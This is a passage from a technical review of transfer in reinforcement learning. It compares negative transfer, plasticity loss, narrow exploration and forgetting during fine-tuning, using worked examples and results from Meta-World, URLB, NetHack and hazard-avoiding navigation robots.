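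The inference about safety is the weakest. The hazards and their cost did not change, so the hazard features learned earlier should have helped the robots. Features poorly suited to reaching the goal would explain a low return more readily than a high cost. The demands on generalisation also differed, because the navigation robots were trained and tested in the same randomised rooms, while the ProcGen agents faced levels they had never seen.

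### What one reward teaches a network to ignore

Pre-training can also leave a network without features that the target task needs. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in small grid worlds, where an agent can simplify a task by treating several states as one.

Their simplest example is a three-by-three grid in which the agent earns a reward for stepping from the middle column into the right one. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so an agent that only has to maximise this reward can merge all nine cells into one. Lehnert and colleagues call such a grouping reward-maximising. A reward-predictive grouping φ must keep enough detail to forecast the rewards that follow any sequence of actions:

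$$\mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid \phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t].$$

In the grid, it can merge the cells within each column but has to keep the three columns separate, because each column is a different number of steps from the reward.

*Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) changes only the reward in this example, moving it to the middle column. An agent on the left now has to go right, and an agent on the right has to go left. The agent can't tell which side it is on from the single merged state, but the three-column grouping still works.

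Lehnert and colleagues checked whether the advantage holds more widely by trying all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states. They scored each grouping on a randomly chosen task, both by how much reward an agent could earn with it and by how accurately it predicted rewards. They then took the best 5% on each measure and tested them on related tasks. Agents using the groupings chosen for prediction earned more on average in column worlds, randomly generated tasks and small mazes. In the mazes, the advantage shrank when they allowed only three groups, because finding a way around walls depends on exact position.

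In a longer experiment, agents learned five mazes in a row. Each maze included an irrelevant signal, such as a light that switched on and off at random, which doubled the number of states to 200. The reward-predictive agent learned which states were equivalent in the first two mazes, and it learned the last three faster. An agent that grouped states with similar Q-values reused an earlier grouping only in the third maze, which was identical to the first. Q-values are a poor basis for grouping because two cells can have the same values for one goal but require different moves for another. In most of these mazes, the walls changed as well as the reward, so the results do not isolate the effect of the reward.

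Grouping states by the rewards they predict would not have helped the robots trained on displacement. Two states that differ only in the position of the goal lead to the same displacement rewards, so the grouping can merge them. Lehnert and colleagues note a similar limit in their example, where grouping states by column would be useless for a task arranged in rows. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) points out that when the old information is irrelevant, the agent has to return to the original state and learn a new representation.

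A fine-tuned network can do this because it still receives every sensor reading. A simple example shows how long it might take. Suppose a robot is in a corridor and its sensor reads *g* = 1 if the goal is to the right and *g* = −1 if it is to the left. A small network estimates the value of moving right as $b + vwg$, where *w* connects the sensor to a hidden feature and *v* connects that feature to the output. The displacement reward is 1 in either direction, so the correct values are *b* = 1 and *vw* = 0. The target reward is 1 for moving towards the goal and 0 for moving away, which requires *b* = ½ and *vw* = ½.

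Each gradient step changes *w* by

$$\eta\, v\,(T - vw),$$

where η is the learning rate and *T* is the correct product, 0 in pre-training and ½ afterwards. The rule for *v* is the same with the two weights exchanged. If both weights start at 0.5 and η is 0.01, pre-training shrinks them towards zero, since any response to the goal sensor counts as an error. Relearning starts slowly because the size of each weight's update is proportional to the other weight:

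| Pre-training updates | Each weight afterwards | Updates on the target reward until *vw* reaches 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 220 |
| 4,800 | 0.1 | 610 |
| 500,000 | 0.01 | 1,070 |

In the worst case shown, pre-training makes the network take nearly five times as long to learn to use the sensor, but the network still learns. A hundred times as much pre-training less than doubles the delay. Real networks have many hidden units, and some may keep a useful response to the goal sensor by chance, which would shorten the delay. A discarded feature is therefore a better explanation for slow learning than for a permanently worse policy. This explanation also fits CPO's success in the static room, where the goal never moved and the robot needed its goal sensor less.

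## Negative transfer and loss of plasticity compared

In the corridor example, pre-training made the network slow only at learning how to respond to its goal sensor. It could still have learned a new value for *b* at full speed. Loss of plasticity, by contrast, makes a network worse at learning almost anything. Either problem could make a displacement-trained robot learn poorly once its reward changes.

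*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures plasticity by training a network on a probe task for *T* steps. If θ stands for the weights beforehand and $\theta_T$ for the weights afterwards, plasticity is the share of the initial loss that training removes:

$$\frac{L(\theta)-L(\theta_T)}{L(\theta)}.$$

If the loss on a probe task falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the plasticity is 0.75. A general loss of plasticity should lower this number on nearly any probe task, whereas negative transfer should lower it only on certain tasks, depending on what the network learned before.

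A third task can help distinguish negative transfer from loss of plasticity. Suppose an agent learns task A and then fails at task B, which it could have learned from scratch. If learning A damaged its general ability to learn, it should also struggle with task C. If A interferes only with B, the agent may learn C normally. The navigation experiments had only one switch, so they can't distinguish the two problems. *AltNet* (2025) and several earlier papers use performance as a proxy for plasticity, but both problems lower performance, so this measure can't distinguish them either.

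### How networks lose plasticity

One suspected cause is dormant units. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative in every state, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, so it usually keeps outputting zero and the network has fewer working units. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a unit as dormant if its output is close to zero across a batch of experience.

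Another is a fall in feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the last hidden layer's outputs vary. If the rank falls from 50 to 5, the output layer has only five features to combine, and it may be unable to treat two states differently even when the new task requires it.

Long training can also reduce the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the slope of the loss changes with the weights. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) cites evidence that the Hessian's rank can collapse, which leaves fewer directions in which later updates can make progress.

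Finally, an agent can overfit to its early experiences so heavily that later ones have too little effect, which is often called primacy bias. This is closer to the damage Igl and colleagues found, where a network fits new data but generalises badly. Lyle and colleagues count both poor generalisation and an inability to fit new data as loss of plasticity.

Nobody has established which of these is the root cause. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies changing data and targets as the most likely cause, but finds no agreed mechanism. It cites a study that found dormant units even in offline reinforcement learning, where the data never change. This suggests that changing targets matter more than changing inputs, and a new reward changes the targets.

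The indicators can also conflict. *PRIME* (2026) trains groups of drones to provide emergency communications. With a standard algorithm, 40–45% of the network units became dormant, compared with 10–18% when the researchers reset units periodically. Yet the standard algorithm had the higher feature rank, 9 to 10 against about 7. The paper attributes the higher rank to noise from nearly dormant units. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), by contrast, the agents that performed best also tended to have a higher rank and fewer dormant units.

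*Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Cherif et al., 2024) tested two of the warning signs by building them into new networks. Starting with weights more than five times their usual scale had little effect on learning. Starting with low-rank weight matrices sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it. So neither sign alone shows that a network can't learn.

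### Push-wall after sweep-into

Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, ran the three-task test on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm. They trained agents on sweep-into, then push-wall, then window-close, for 3 million steps each. At each switch they fine-tuned the networks without constraining the weights to stay near their old values.

Both SAC and PPO can learn push-wall from scratch within 3 million steps. The paper reports a success rate close to 1 in one place and around 0.8 in another. After training on sweep-into, both algorithms failed to learn push-wall at all. They then did much better on window-close, by a margin that depended on the algorithm. A network that had lost its general ability to learn should have struggled with that task too.

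The researchers also checked four indicators of plasticity loss in the actor and critic, and tried a remedy aimed at each:

| Indicator | Reading during push-wall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant units | High, which suggests lost plasticity | ReDo, which resets dormant units |
| Feature rank | Low, which suggests lost plasticity | InFeR, which adds a penalty to preserve the rank |
| Weight deviation (how far the weights move) | High, which suggests the network is still learning | CReLU, which gives each unit a second output that is active when the first is zero |
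| Rank of the Hessian | High, which suggests curvature remains | Wasserstein regularisation, which keeps the distribution of weights near its starting point |

None of the four remedies brought the success rate on push-wall close to that of an agent trained from scratch. Ahn and colleagues conclude that existing accounts of plasticity loss don't explain the failure, and that push-wall was hard to learn because the agent had learned sweep-into first.

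The agent's success on the third task, window-close, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task may be easy enough for a partly damaged network to learn. The agent had also just spent 3 million steps failing at push-wall, which may have changed its networks. It would help to run the sequence with window-close second and push-wall third. If the agent still learned window-close but not push-wall, the order of the two tasks would not explain the difference.

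### Patterns in 780 runs

To see how common the problem is, Ahn and colleagues chose 24 tasks that SAC could learn from scratch and sorted them into eight groups by the first word of their names. They paired three of the groups, Plate, Push and Sweep, with all eight in both orders, which gives 39 distinct ordered pairs. They ran each pair with ten random seeds and two algorithms, drawing the tasks at random from each group, for a total of 780 experiments. They measured the success rate on the second task minus the success rate when learning that task from scratch.

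Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO. With SAC, it depended on the group:

| Group | Effect on the next task when learned first | Effect of an earlier task when learned second |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | Rarely harmful | Rarely harmful |
| Push | Little harm | Often harmful |
| Sweep | Harmful | Harmful |

These patterns show that the tasks matter, but they don't rule out a general loss of plasticity. Some first tasks might damage a network more than others, and some second tasks might need more plasticity. Sweep would then do more damage as a first task and need more plasticity as a second task, while Push would only need more plasticity. A crossed pattern would be stronger evidence against a general loss, because general damage can't easily explain why task A would prevent an agent from learning C but not D, while task B would prevent it from learning D but not C.

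The researchers also tested 24 pairs of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms. Negative transfer was again worse with PPO than with SAC. With SAC, training first on a task in which a fish has to turn upright rarely harmed later learning, but the fish task was often learned less well when it came second. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the published version of the paper, reports that methods designed to promote positive transfer did not solve the problem either.

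Wołczyk and colleagues found almost no harm when they copied only the actor between robot-arm tasks. The two results are compatible, because Ahn and colleagues also copied the critic and used different tasks. Together, they suggest that negative transfer is common in some settings, but that copying a policy does not usually cause it.

### Resetting the learner

Ahn and colleagues' method, Reset and Distill, avoids negative transfer by never starting a new task from old weights. It uses one learner that practises in the environment and a separate policy that stores what the learner has mastered:

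1. Give the learner's actor and critic new random weights.
2. Train the learner on the current task with SAC or PPO.
3. Run the trained actor and record the states it visits and its action probabilities.
4. Train the stored policy to imitate these records, along with a small sample saved from each earlier task.
5. Save a small sample from the current task and return to the first step.

The loss for the stored policy, $\pi_{\text{store}}$, has one part for the new task and one for the old tasks:

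$$\sum_{\text{new}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{store}}\big) + \sum_{\text{old}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{store}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The first part teaches the stored policy the new task, and the second keeps its behaviour on old tasks close to what it was. The samples from old tasks can be small, since varying their size between 1,000 and 10,000 steps per task made no noticeable difference. Using more records of the new task improved the results.

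The researchers compared methods on sequences of eight tasks. They built an easy sequence from task pairs that had shown no negative transfer, and a hard one with six pairs that had shown it. In the table, transfer is the success rate immediately after learning each task minus the success rate when training from scratch, averaged over the sequence. ClonEx keeps old skills by imitation but continues training from the old weights. For PPO, the researchers used only the imitation part of ClonEx.

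| Method | Easy sequence, SAC | Easy sequence, PPO | Hard sequence, SAC | Hard sequence, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.379 | −0.500 | −0.624 |
| ClonEx | −0.057 | −0.425 | −0.513 | −0.608 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.196 | −0.325 | −0.558 | −0.610 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.117 | −0.075 | −0.503 | −0.462 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.002 | 0.025 | −0.041 | 0.025 |

Because the learner starts from scratch each time, a transfer score near zero is almost guaranteed. The scores therefore confirm that the old weights caused the failures, but not how they did so. They also show that an agent trained this way can't benefit from earlier tasks, a drawback the authors acknowledge.

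The PPO results on the easy sequence suggest that general loss of plasticity played some part. Fine-tuning lost 0.379, although Ahn and colleagues had chosen pairs without negative transfer. If those pairs were harmless for PPO as well as SAC, the damage must have built up over the sequence. Adding InFeR, a remedy for plasticity loss, to ClonEx reduced the loss from 0.425 to 0.075. On the hard sequence, InFeR helped PPO much less and SAC hardly at all. The data therefore seem to show both negative transfer and general loss of plasticity.

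A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that old knowledge can interfere with a new task. It used an adapted version of Progress & Compress, in which one network learns the current task, another stores earlier knowledge, and an adaptor feeds the stored network's features to the learning network. The experiment tested SAC on the three-task sequence with and without the adaptor, and with and without resetting the learning network. Only the version that reset the network and removed the adaptor learned push-wall.

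A reset network has not lost any plasticity, so its failure with the adaptor suggests that the old features it received are the cause, which would fit the legacy feature explanation. But the adaptor might make learning harder regardless of which features it carries, for instance because they are on the wrong scale. Passing features from an untrained network through the adaptor would test this.

Resetting everything would be a poor solution for the navigation robots, because it would discard the hazard avoidance that pre-training was supposed to provide. Reset and Distill would preserve the old behaviour in its stored policy, but the new learner would still start out unsafe.

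A partial reset keeps more of what the agent has learned than a full reset does. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, in which only the reward changes between stages, copies the old policy but sets the weights of its last layer to zero. The agent keeps its old features but loses its old choice of actions. This could also be dangerous for a robot on a hazardous floor, because the robot must choose the right action as well as detect the hazard.

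### When only the reward changes

Meta-World tasks differ in more than their rewards. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes push-wall as moving a puck around obstacles to a target, and the state contains the positions of the arm and the objects. Switching to window-close replaces the puck with a window. An agent may therefore fail because its inputs are unfamiliar or the new task needs different movements, rather than because the reward changed. The results of Ahn and colleagues apply only indirectly to the navigation robots, because those robots stayed in the same kind of room.

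Chung and colleagues isolated the reward more cleanly. Their agent moved through a 15-by-15 grid divided into nine rooms and always started from the same cell. Every 40,000 steps the goal moved without warning, while the walls and movements stayed the same. The reward at each step depended on the length of the shortest path to the goal, so the agent could learn without first finding the goal by chance. The researchers ran PPO with 50 seeds.

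Ordinary PPO and several remedies often got stuck at a success rate of zero after the goal moved. An agent with Parseval regularisation made progress on almost every goal. This method adds a penalty for the weight matrix *W* of each layer except the last:

$$\lambda\,\lVert WW^\top - sI\rVert_F^2.$$

Each row of *W* holds the weights that feed one unit, *I* is the identity matrix, *s* sets the desired scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the rows are perpendicular and all have squared length *s*. The units then respond to different combinations of inputs, and gradients grow or shrink evenly as they pass back through the layer.

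This is good evidence that a change of reward alone can stop a network from learning, and that preserving its general ability to learn can help. The penalty contains no information about any goal, so it can't work by removing knowledge of a particular one. However, the comparison doesn't include an agent trained from scratch on each goal, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from earlier training. The penalty might also help an agent learn its first goal.

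Parseval regularisation also performed best on 20 sequences of ten Meta-World tasks, where CReLU did no better than ordinary units. This weakens one of Ahn and colleagues' arguments, because the failure of four remedies doesn't rule out plasticity loss if a fifth works on similar tasks. However, nobody appears to have tried Parseval regularisation on push-wall after sweep-into.

Slow adaptation to a new reward isn't always caused by a neural network losing plasticity. *Active inference* (2019) describes an experiment in which a reward repeatedly moved between locations. A Bayesian agent that counted where it had found the reward took more episodes to adapt to each successive move, because new evidence had to outweigh a growing number of old counts. Old rewards left in a replay buffer could similarly slow a critic's adaptation.

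### Where the question stands in 2026

Recent papers still disagree about whether negative transfer and loss of plasticity are separate problems. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Ahn and colleagues but treats negative transfer as a crucial factor in loss of plasticity. Its method runs a statistical test on each new task to decide whether to use earlier knowledge. If the test favors using it, the method penalizes the new learner for departing from the old policy. The paper notes that safety-critical uses such as driving would need a more rigorous test. On a hazardous floor, collecting the data for that test could cause harm.

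Resetting weights is not always the best response. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) changed simulated environments gradually, for example by varying a walking robot's mass, and methods that protected existing weights outperformed methods that reset some of them. In another of their environments, the rewards for reaching a green and a yellow box swapped places, but the floor's slipperiness also drifted, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward swap. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found less plasticity loss when tasks changed gradually. The navigation experiments switched from displacement to the target reward all at once, which is the harder case.

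A single switch may still cause little general damage. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on mathematics, programming and question-answering in turn, for 20 epochs each. At each switch, the model's internal changes began to favour the current task, and later tasks became only slightly harder to learn. The tasks were supervised, so the correct answers didn't depend on what the model did, and the result is therefore only suggestive for reinforcement learning.

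Other researchers have focused on better remedies. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) selects units to reset by the size of their gradients, because measuring their outputs worked poorly in an advanced image-based agent. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with many connections removed kept their plasticity without resets. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) changes how much each stored experience counts in training, rather than modifying the network. Improved performance alone does not show which problem a remedy solved.

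General loss of plasticity is probably not the main reason pre-training failed to help the navigation robots. Pre-trained CPO improved greatly in the static room, which would be hard for a network that had become worse at learning in general. The networks also had only two hidden layers, and *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that dormant units become more common as networks get deeper. But the length of pre-training is unknown, and SAC-Lagrangian's reuse of stored data could encourage overfitting to early experience.

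Engineers could test whether the displacement-trained networks have kept their general ability to fit new targets by training them and new networks to predict random numbers from the same lidar readings. If the old networks learned about as quickly as the new ones, that ability would be intact. Any remaining difficulty would have to come from something specific to the two rewards, or from the experience that the old policy collected. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the effect of that experience is hard to separate from learning ability in reinforcement learning, because an agent's policy determines what data it gets.

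## Narrow exploration and forgotten skills

A robot learns only from the states it visits and the actions it tries, and a copied policy determines both from the first step. Even with an accurate critic and good features, the robot can fail if the copied policy rarely produces the experience it needs.

### Actions the old policy almost never takes

Suppose a robot can reach a goal beside a hazard only by choosing a slow movement five times in a row. A new policy that picks at random among four movements does this once in 1,024 attempts on average. A policy trained on displacement has learned that slow movements earn little, so it may choose them much less often. The table assumes one attempt per episode and 1,250 episodes, the minimum possible for 1.25 million interactions in the static room.

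| Chance of choosing the slow movement at each step | Average attempts per success | Chance of at least one success in 1,250 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,024 | 71% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 3.2 million | 0.04% |
| 1% | 10 billion | About 1 in 8 million |

If the robot earns a reward only for arriving, the pre-trained policy will almost never earn it and will have nothing to learn from. The navigation tasks were easier in this respect because they also rewarded progress at each step, so a robot could learn from a single slow movement in the right direction.

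A confident policy learns slowly even when it receives a reward at every step. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and its only adjustable number is the log-odds of the better action. If it takes that action with probability *p*, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is *p*(1−*p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only 0.0099 when *p* is 1%. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising *p* to 90% takes about 130 average updates from 50%, about 1,200 from 1% and about 10,000 from 0.1%.

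Displacement training made the guide cover more of the floor in the two easier rooms, so the displacement-trained robots may not have had a serious exploration problem. A robot with a policy like the guide's would probably have passed near the goal often, though usually at high speed.

### Pre-training to explore

One way to avoid narrow experience is to pre-train an agent to explore, which is why Yang and colleagues rewarded displacement. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight auxiliary rewards that require no task, using the same learning algorithm for each. Their agents controlled a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot or robot arm. After up to 2 million steps of pre-training, each agent had 100,000 steps to learn a task such as walking, jumping or reaching for a point. The researchers copied both the actor and the critic to the new task and emptied the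 store of old data.

The table shows scores for two walking tasks after 2 million steps of pre-training. Higher is better.

| Auxiliary reward | What the agent earned it for | Four-legged robot, using exact body readings | Two-legged walker, using images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | | 229 | 141 |
| ICM | Reaching states that a model predicts badly | 143 | 274 |
| Disagreement | Reaching states on which several models disagree | 721 | 424 |
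| RND | Reaching states for which a network cannot predict a fixed random network's output | 826 | 321 |
| APT | Reaching states far from others it has visited | 434 | 35 |

The choice of auxiliary reward made a large difference. ICM and RND both reward prediction errors, yet RND more than tripled the four-legged robot's score and ICM lowered it. APT helped the four-legged robot, but the walker did far worse with APT than when it learned from scratch.

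Across all twelve tasks, the best methods reached 40–70% of the score of an agent fully trained on the task. When agents received exact readings, learning from scratch was competitive with most kinds of pre-training. Pre-training helped more when they received images, probably because the agents had already learned to interpret them. Laskin and colleagues grouped the methods into three types and compared different lengths of pre-training for each combination of type, body and input. In 9 of the 18 combinations, longer pre-training either didn't improve later learning or made it worse.

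Because the agents kept both the old policy and the old critic, these results can't show which was responsible. Laskin and colleagues suspect that a better fine-tuning method would remove part of the problem.

Rewards for learning distinct skills did worst overall. One such method, DIAYN, gives the agent one of 16 labels and rewards it when a classifier can guess the label from the agent's state. The episodes have a fixed length and continue after a fall, so the agent can earn this reward by lying on the ground in 16 different poses. Laskin and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor results. An agent that starts a walking task with such a policy may get little experience of standing.

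Other experiments had more success. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports better results on the image tasks when agents also learned a predictive model of their world. In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021), agents pre-trained on a novelty reward called C-BET did better in small grid worlds than those pre-trained on other novelty rewards. C-BET was also the only one that transferred to a difficult maze of several rooms. A reward based on visit counts failed to transfer, although an agent trained from scratch with it could solve that maze. So an auxiliary reward can help an agent explore during a task and still be a poor choice for pre-training.

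Another approach uses pre-trained policies to collect data rather than as starting weights. *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation* (2023) attributes one such method, Behavior Transfer, to Campos and colleagues (2021). *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) starts from a model, trained without rewards, that can produce many policies, each selected by a list of numbers called a task vector. To learn about a new reward, the method runs the policies selected by several task vectors, so the agent is not tied to the behavior of a single old policy.

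### Barriers between the old solution and the new one

Fine-tuning may still fail if every gradual path from the old behaviour to the new one passes through heavily penalised states. Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) studied this problem in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes*, using tasks with the same physics and penalised states but different rewards.

Suppose a car has learned to pass a barrier on the right, and a new reward favours the left. The car passes on the right if its steering value is above 0.5, passes on the left if the value is below −0.5, and otherwise hits the barrier. Its policy draws the value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The new reward is 5 for the right, 10 for the left and 7.5 for the middle, with a further penalty of 100 for hitting the barrier.

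| Average steering value | Expected reward with the penalty | Expected reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | −43.7 | 6.3 |
| 0 | −87.9 | 7.5 |
| −0.5 | −41.2 | 8.8 |
| −1 (left) | 7.7 | 9.9 |

The left is better, but steering slightly towards it lowers the expected reward, so gradient updates push the car further right. Without the penalty, every step to the left would increase the expected reward.

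Cao and colleagues describe such cases with homotopy classes. Two routes belong to the same class if one can be gradually deformed into the other without touching a barrier. They extend the idea from physical barriers to any states with a large penalty −*M*, and from single routes to the random routes a policy produces.

To define a gradual change in random routes, they use a distance called $W_\infty$:

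$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{(x,y)\in\mathrm{supp}(\gamma)} d(x,y).$$

Here μ and ν are two distributions of routes, γ is a way of matching one to the other, and *d* is the distance between two routes. The measure is the length of the longest move, using the matching that makes this length as short as possible. Suppose the left and right routes are 4 metres apart and a policy raises its chance of going left from 10% to 11%. The average move is 4 centimetres, but $W_\infty$ is 4 metres because some probability has to move from the right route to the left.

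They prove that if actions change gradually with the policy's weights, and next states change gradually with the current state and action, then whole routes also change gradually with the weights. In the proof, a small change in the weights causes a small change in the first action, then in the next state, and so on along the route. Fine-tuning with small enough updates therefore has to pass through the barrier to reach a solution in another class.

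The theorem does not prove that fine-tuning will fail at the barrier, because that depends on the penalty and the size of the updates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that large updates can get past the barrier, at the risk of unstable training. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that chooses between separate actions such as "left" and "right", because such a policy can shift probability from one to the other without trying anything in between.

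To get past a barrier, Cao and colleagues first remove the penalty and fine-tune the old policy on the rest of the target reward. They then restore the penalty in stages, either by raising it from a small fraction of *M* to the full amount, or by applying the full penalty to a small part of the barrier and enlarging that part. With a single barrier and small enough stages, the second method reaches the best policy if the learning algorithm finds the best policy at every stage.

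The table shows the average number of training steps, in thousands, that each method needed to come close to the desired return. The last column is for the method that enlarges the barrier. "Over" means more than half of the runs did not reach the return within the limit.

| Change of task | From scratch | Ordinary fine-tuning | Penalty removed, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering past a wide barrier on the other side | 77 | 241 | 112 |
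| Steering past two barriers, both on the other side | 169 | Over 300 | 48 |
| Landing a spacecraft from the other side of a barrier | 232 | Over 300 | 80 |
| Reaching to the other side of a wall with a robot arm | Over 500 | Over 500 | 309 |
| Walking with one leg joint held up instead of down | 2,290 | 2,059 | 1,420 |
| Feeding a person with a spoon pointing down instead of up | 494 | Over 2,000 | 416 |

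Ordinary fine-tuning was slower than learning from scratch in four of the six tasks, a clear case of negative transfer. The new method did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all six, although learning from scratch was faster for the wide barrier.

The barrier may not account for the whole delay. None of these comparisons includes a new reward on the same side of the barrier, which would show how quickly the agent adapts without having to cross. Fine-tuning in the opposite direction was easy for the walking robot even though the forbidden joint angles were the same. Fine-tuning also failed with a barrier of size 3 but succeeded with larger barriers of sizes 5 and 7, although each of those results came from only five random seeds.

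More random exploration sometimes helped. When Cao and colleagues multiplied the bonus for random actions by five, the spacecraft learned to land on the new side in about 113,000 steps, while ordinary fine-tuning had failed after 300,000. The same change did not help the car get past its widest barrier.

Hazards could form similar barriers in the navigation experiments when SAC-Lagrangian's safety weight β is large. But CPO's small policy updates should make barriers harder to cross, yet CPO was the only algorithm that clearly benefited from pre-training. The robots also started from random positions, so their old policies had probably already learned to pass hazards on different sides.

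Removing the penalty makes sense in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. In the real world, it would cause the harm that pre-training was meant to prevent. In a constrained task, the equivalent would be to raise the cost limit *d* and lower it again later.

### Skills lost before the agent needs them

An agent can also lose useful behaviour during fine-tuning. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied tasks in which the agent must get through early states before it can reach later ones. If it trains only on the early states for a long time, the updates can ruin the skills it had already learned for the later ones.

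They distinguish two forms of the problem:

- **State coverage gap:** The old policy works well in the later states but has never learned the early ones. For example, a robot can pick up an object but must first learn to open the drawer that contains it.
- **Imperfect cloning gap:** The old policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. Its small errors add up, so it rarely gets past the early states, and its skill in the later states declines from lack of practice. A small change of reward can also cause this.

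The simplest example is an agent that walks right along a corridor to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. The agent observes −*c* on the way out and *c* on the way back. Its log-odds of moving right are *wo* + *b*, where *o* is the observation and *w* and *b* are adjustable weights. Pre-training teaches the agent only the way back.

When the agent practises the way out, each update changes *b* by some amount *u* and *w* by −*cu*. The log-odds of moving right change by *u*(1 + *c*²) on the way out and by *u*(1 − *c*²) on the way back. If *c* is 0.5, each update that improves the way out also pushes the agent in the wrong direction on the way back, by 60% as much. If *c* is 2, the same practice strengthens the old skill. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when *c* was smaller and when the corridor was longer, because in a longer corridor the agent took longer to reach the apple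 and return to the part it knew.

The largest experiment used NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The researchers started with a network trained to imitate a strong game-playing program on 115 billion recorded steps. It scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level. After fine-tuning with a version of PPO, the average results over 1,000 games per run were:

| Training | Score | Dungeon level |
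|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed almost all the benefit of pre-training. An untrained critic is unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers first trained the critic for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. However, they turned off the bonus for random actions when they used the three methods for keeping old skills. The bonus pushes a policy away from confident choices, so it could explain part of the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and those methods.

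In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with a fixed sequence of rooms, the agent first trained only from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the beginning. It took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7, and by then its success rate there had dropped considerably. The rate later improved but never returned to its original level. With behavioural cloning, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout.

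### Four ways to keep old skills

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four methods and applied penalties only to the actor. In the table, $\pi_*$ is the pre-trained policy and $\pi$ is the current one.

| Method | How it works | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Adds a penalty $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{*,i})^2$ for moving weights away from their old values | Improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but other methods did better |
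| Behavioural cloning | Adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*\,\|\,\pi)$ in saved states from pre-training | Best in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot-arm tasks |
| Kickstarting | Adds the same penalty in the states that the agent currently visits | Best in NetHack, but failed in the other two |
| Episodic memory | Keeps old experience in a tenth of the replay buffer | Helped the robot arm, which used SAC |

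In EWC, $F_i$ measures how strongly the old policy depends on weight *i*, so weights with a low $F_i$ can change freely. Kickstarting suited NetHack because the old policy was reasonably good everywhere. It failed where the early states were new, because it made the agent imitate a policy that had never learned how to act in those states.

The robot-arm experiments test the explanation most directly. The arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. It had already learned the last two tasks perfectly. Ordinary fine-tuning gave almost the same results as learning from scratch, while an agent with behavioural cloning completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

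The researchers then varied the number of new tasks that came before the familiar ones. The table shows forward transfer for the task of pushing an object around a wall. A value of zero means no advantage over learning from scratch.

| New tasks to complete first | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
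| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The 90% confidence interval for ordinary fine-tuning includes zero in every row. When the familiar tasks came first, the agent did not forget them, and ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as, or slightly better than, the methods for keeping old skills. This is strong evidence that the delay causes the damage, because the network had learned the same skills in both cases.

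Keeping a skill can require very little data. Behavioural cloning still worked on the robot arm with only 100 saved examples, although performance on the familiar tasks initially dropped further.

### Whether to keep or reset the old policy

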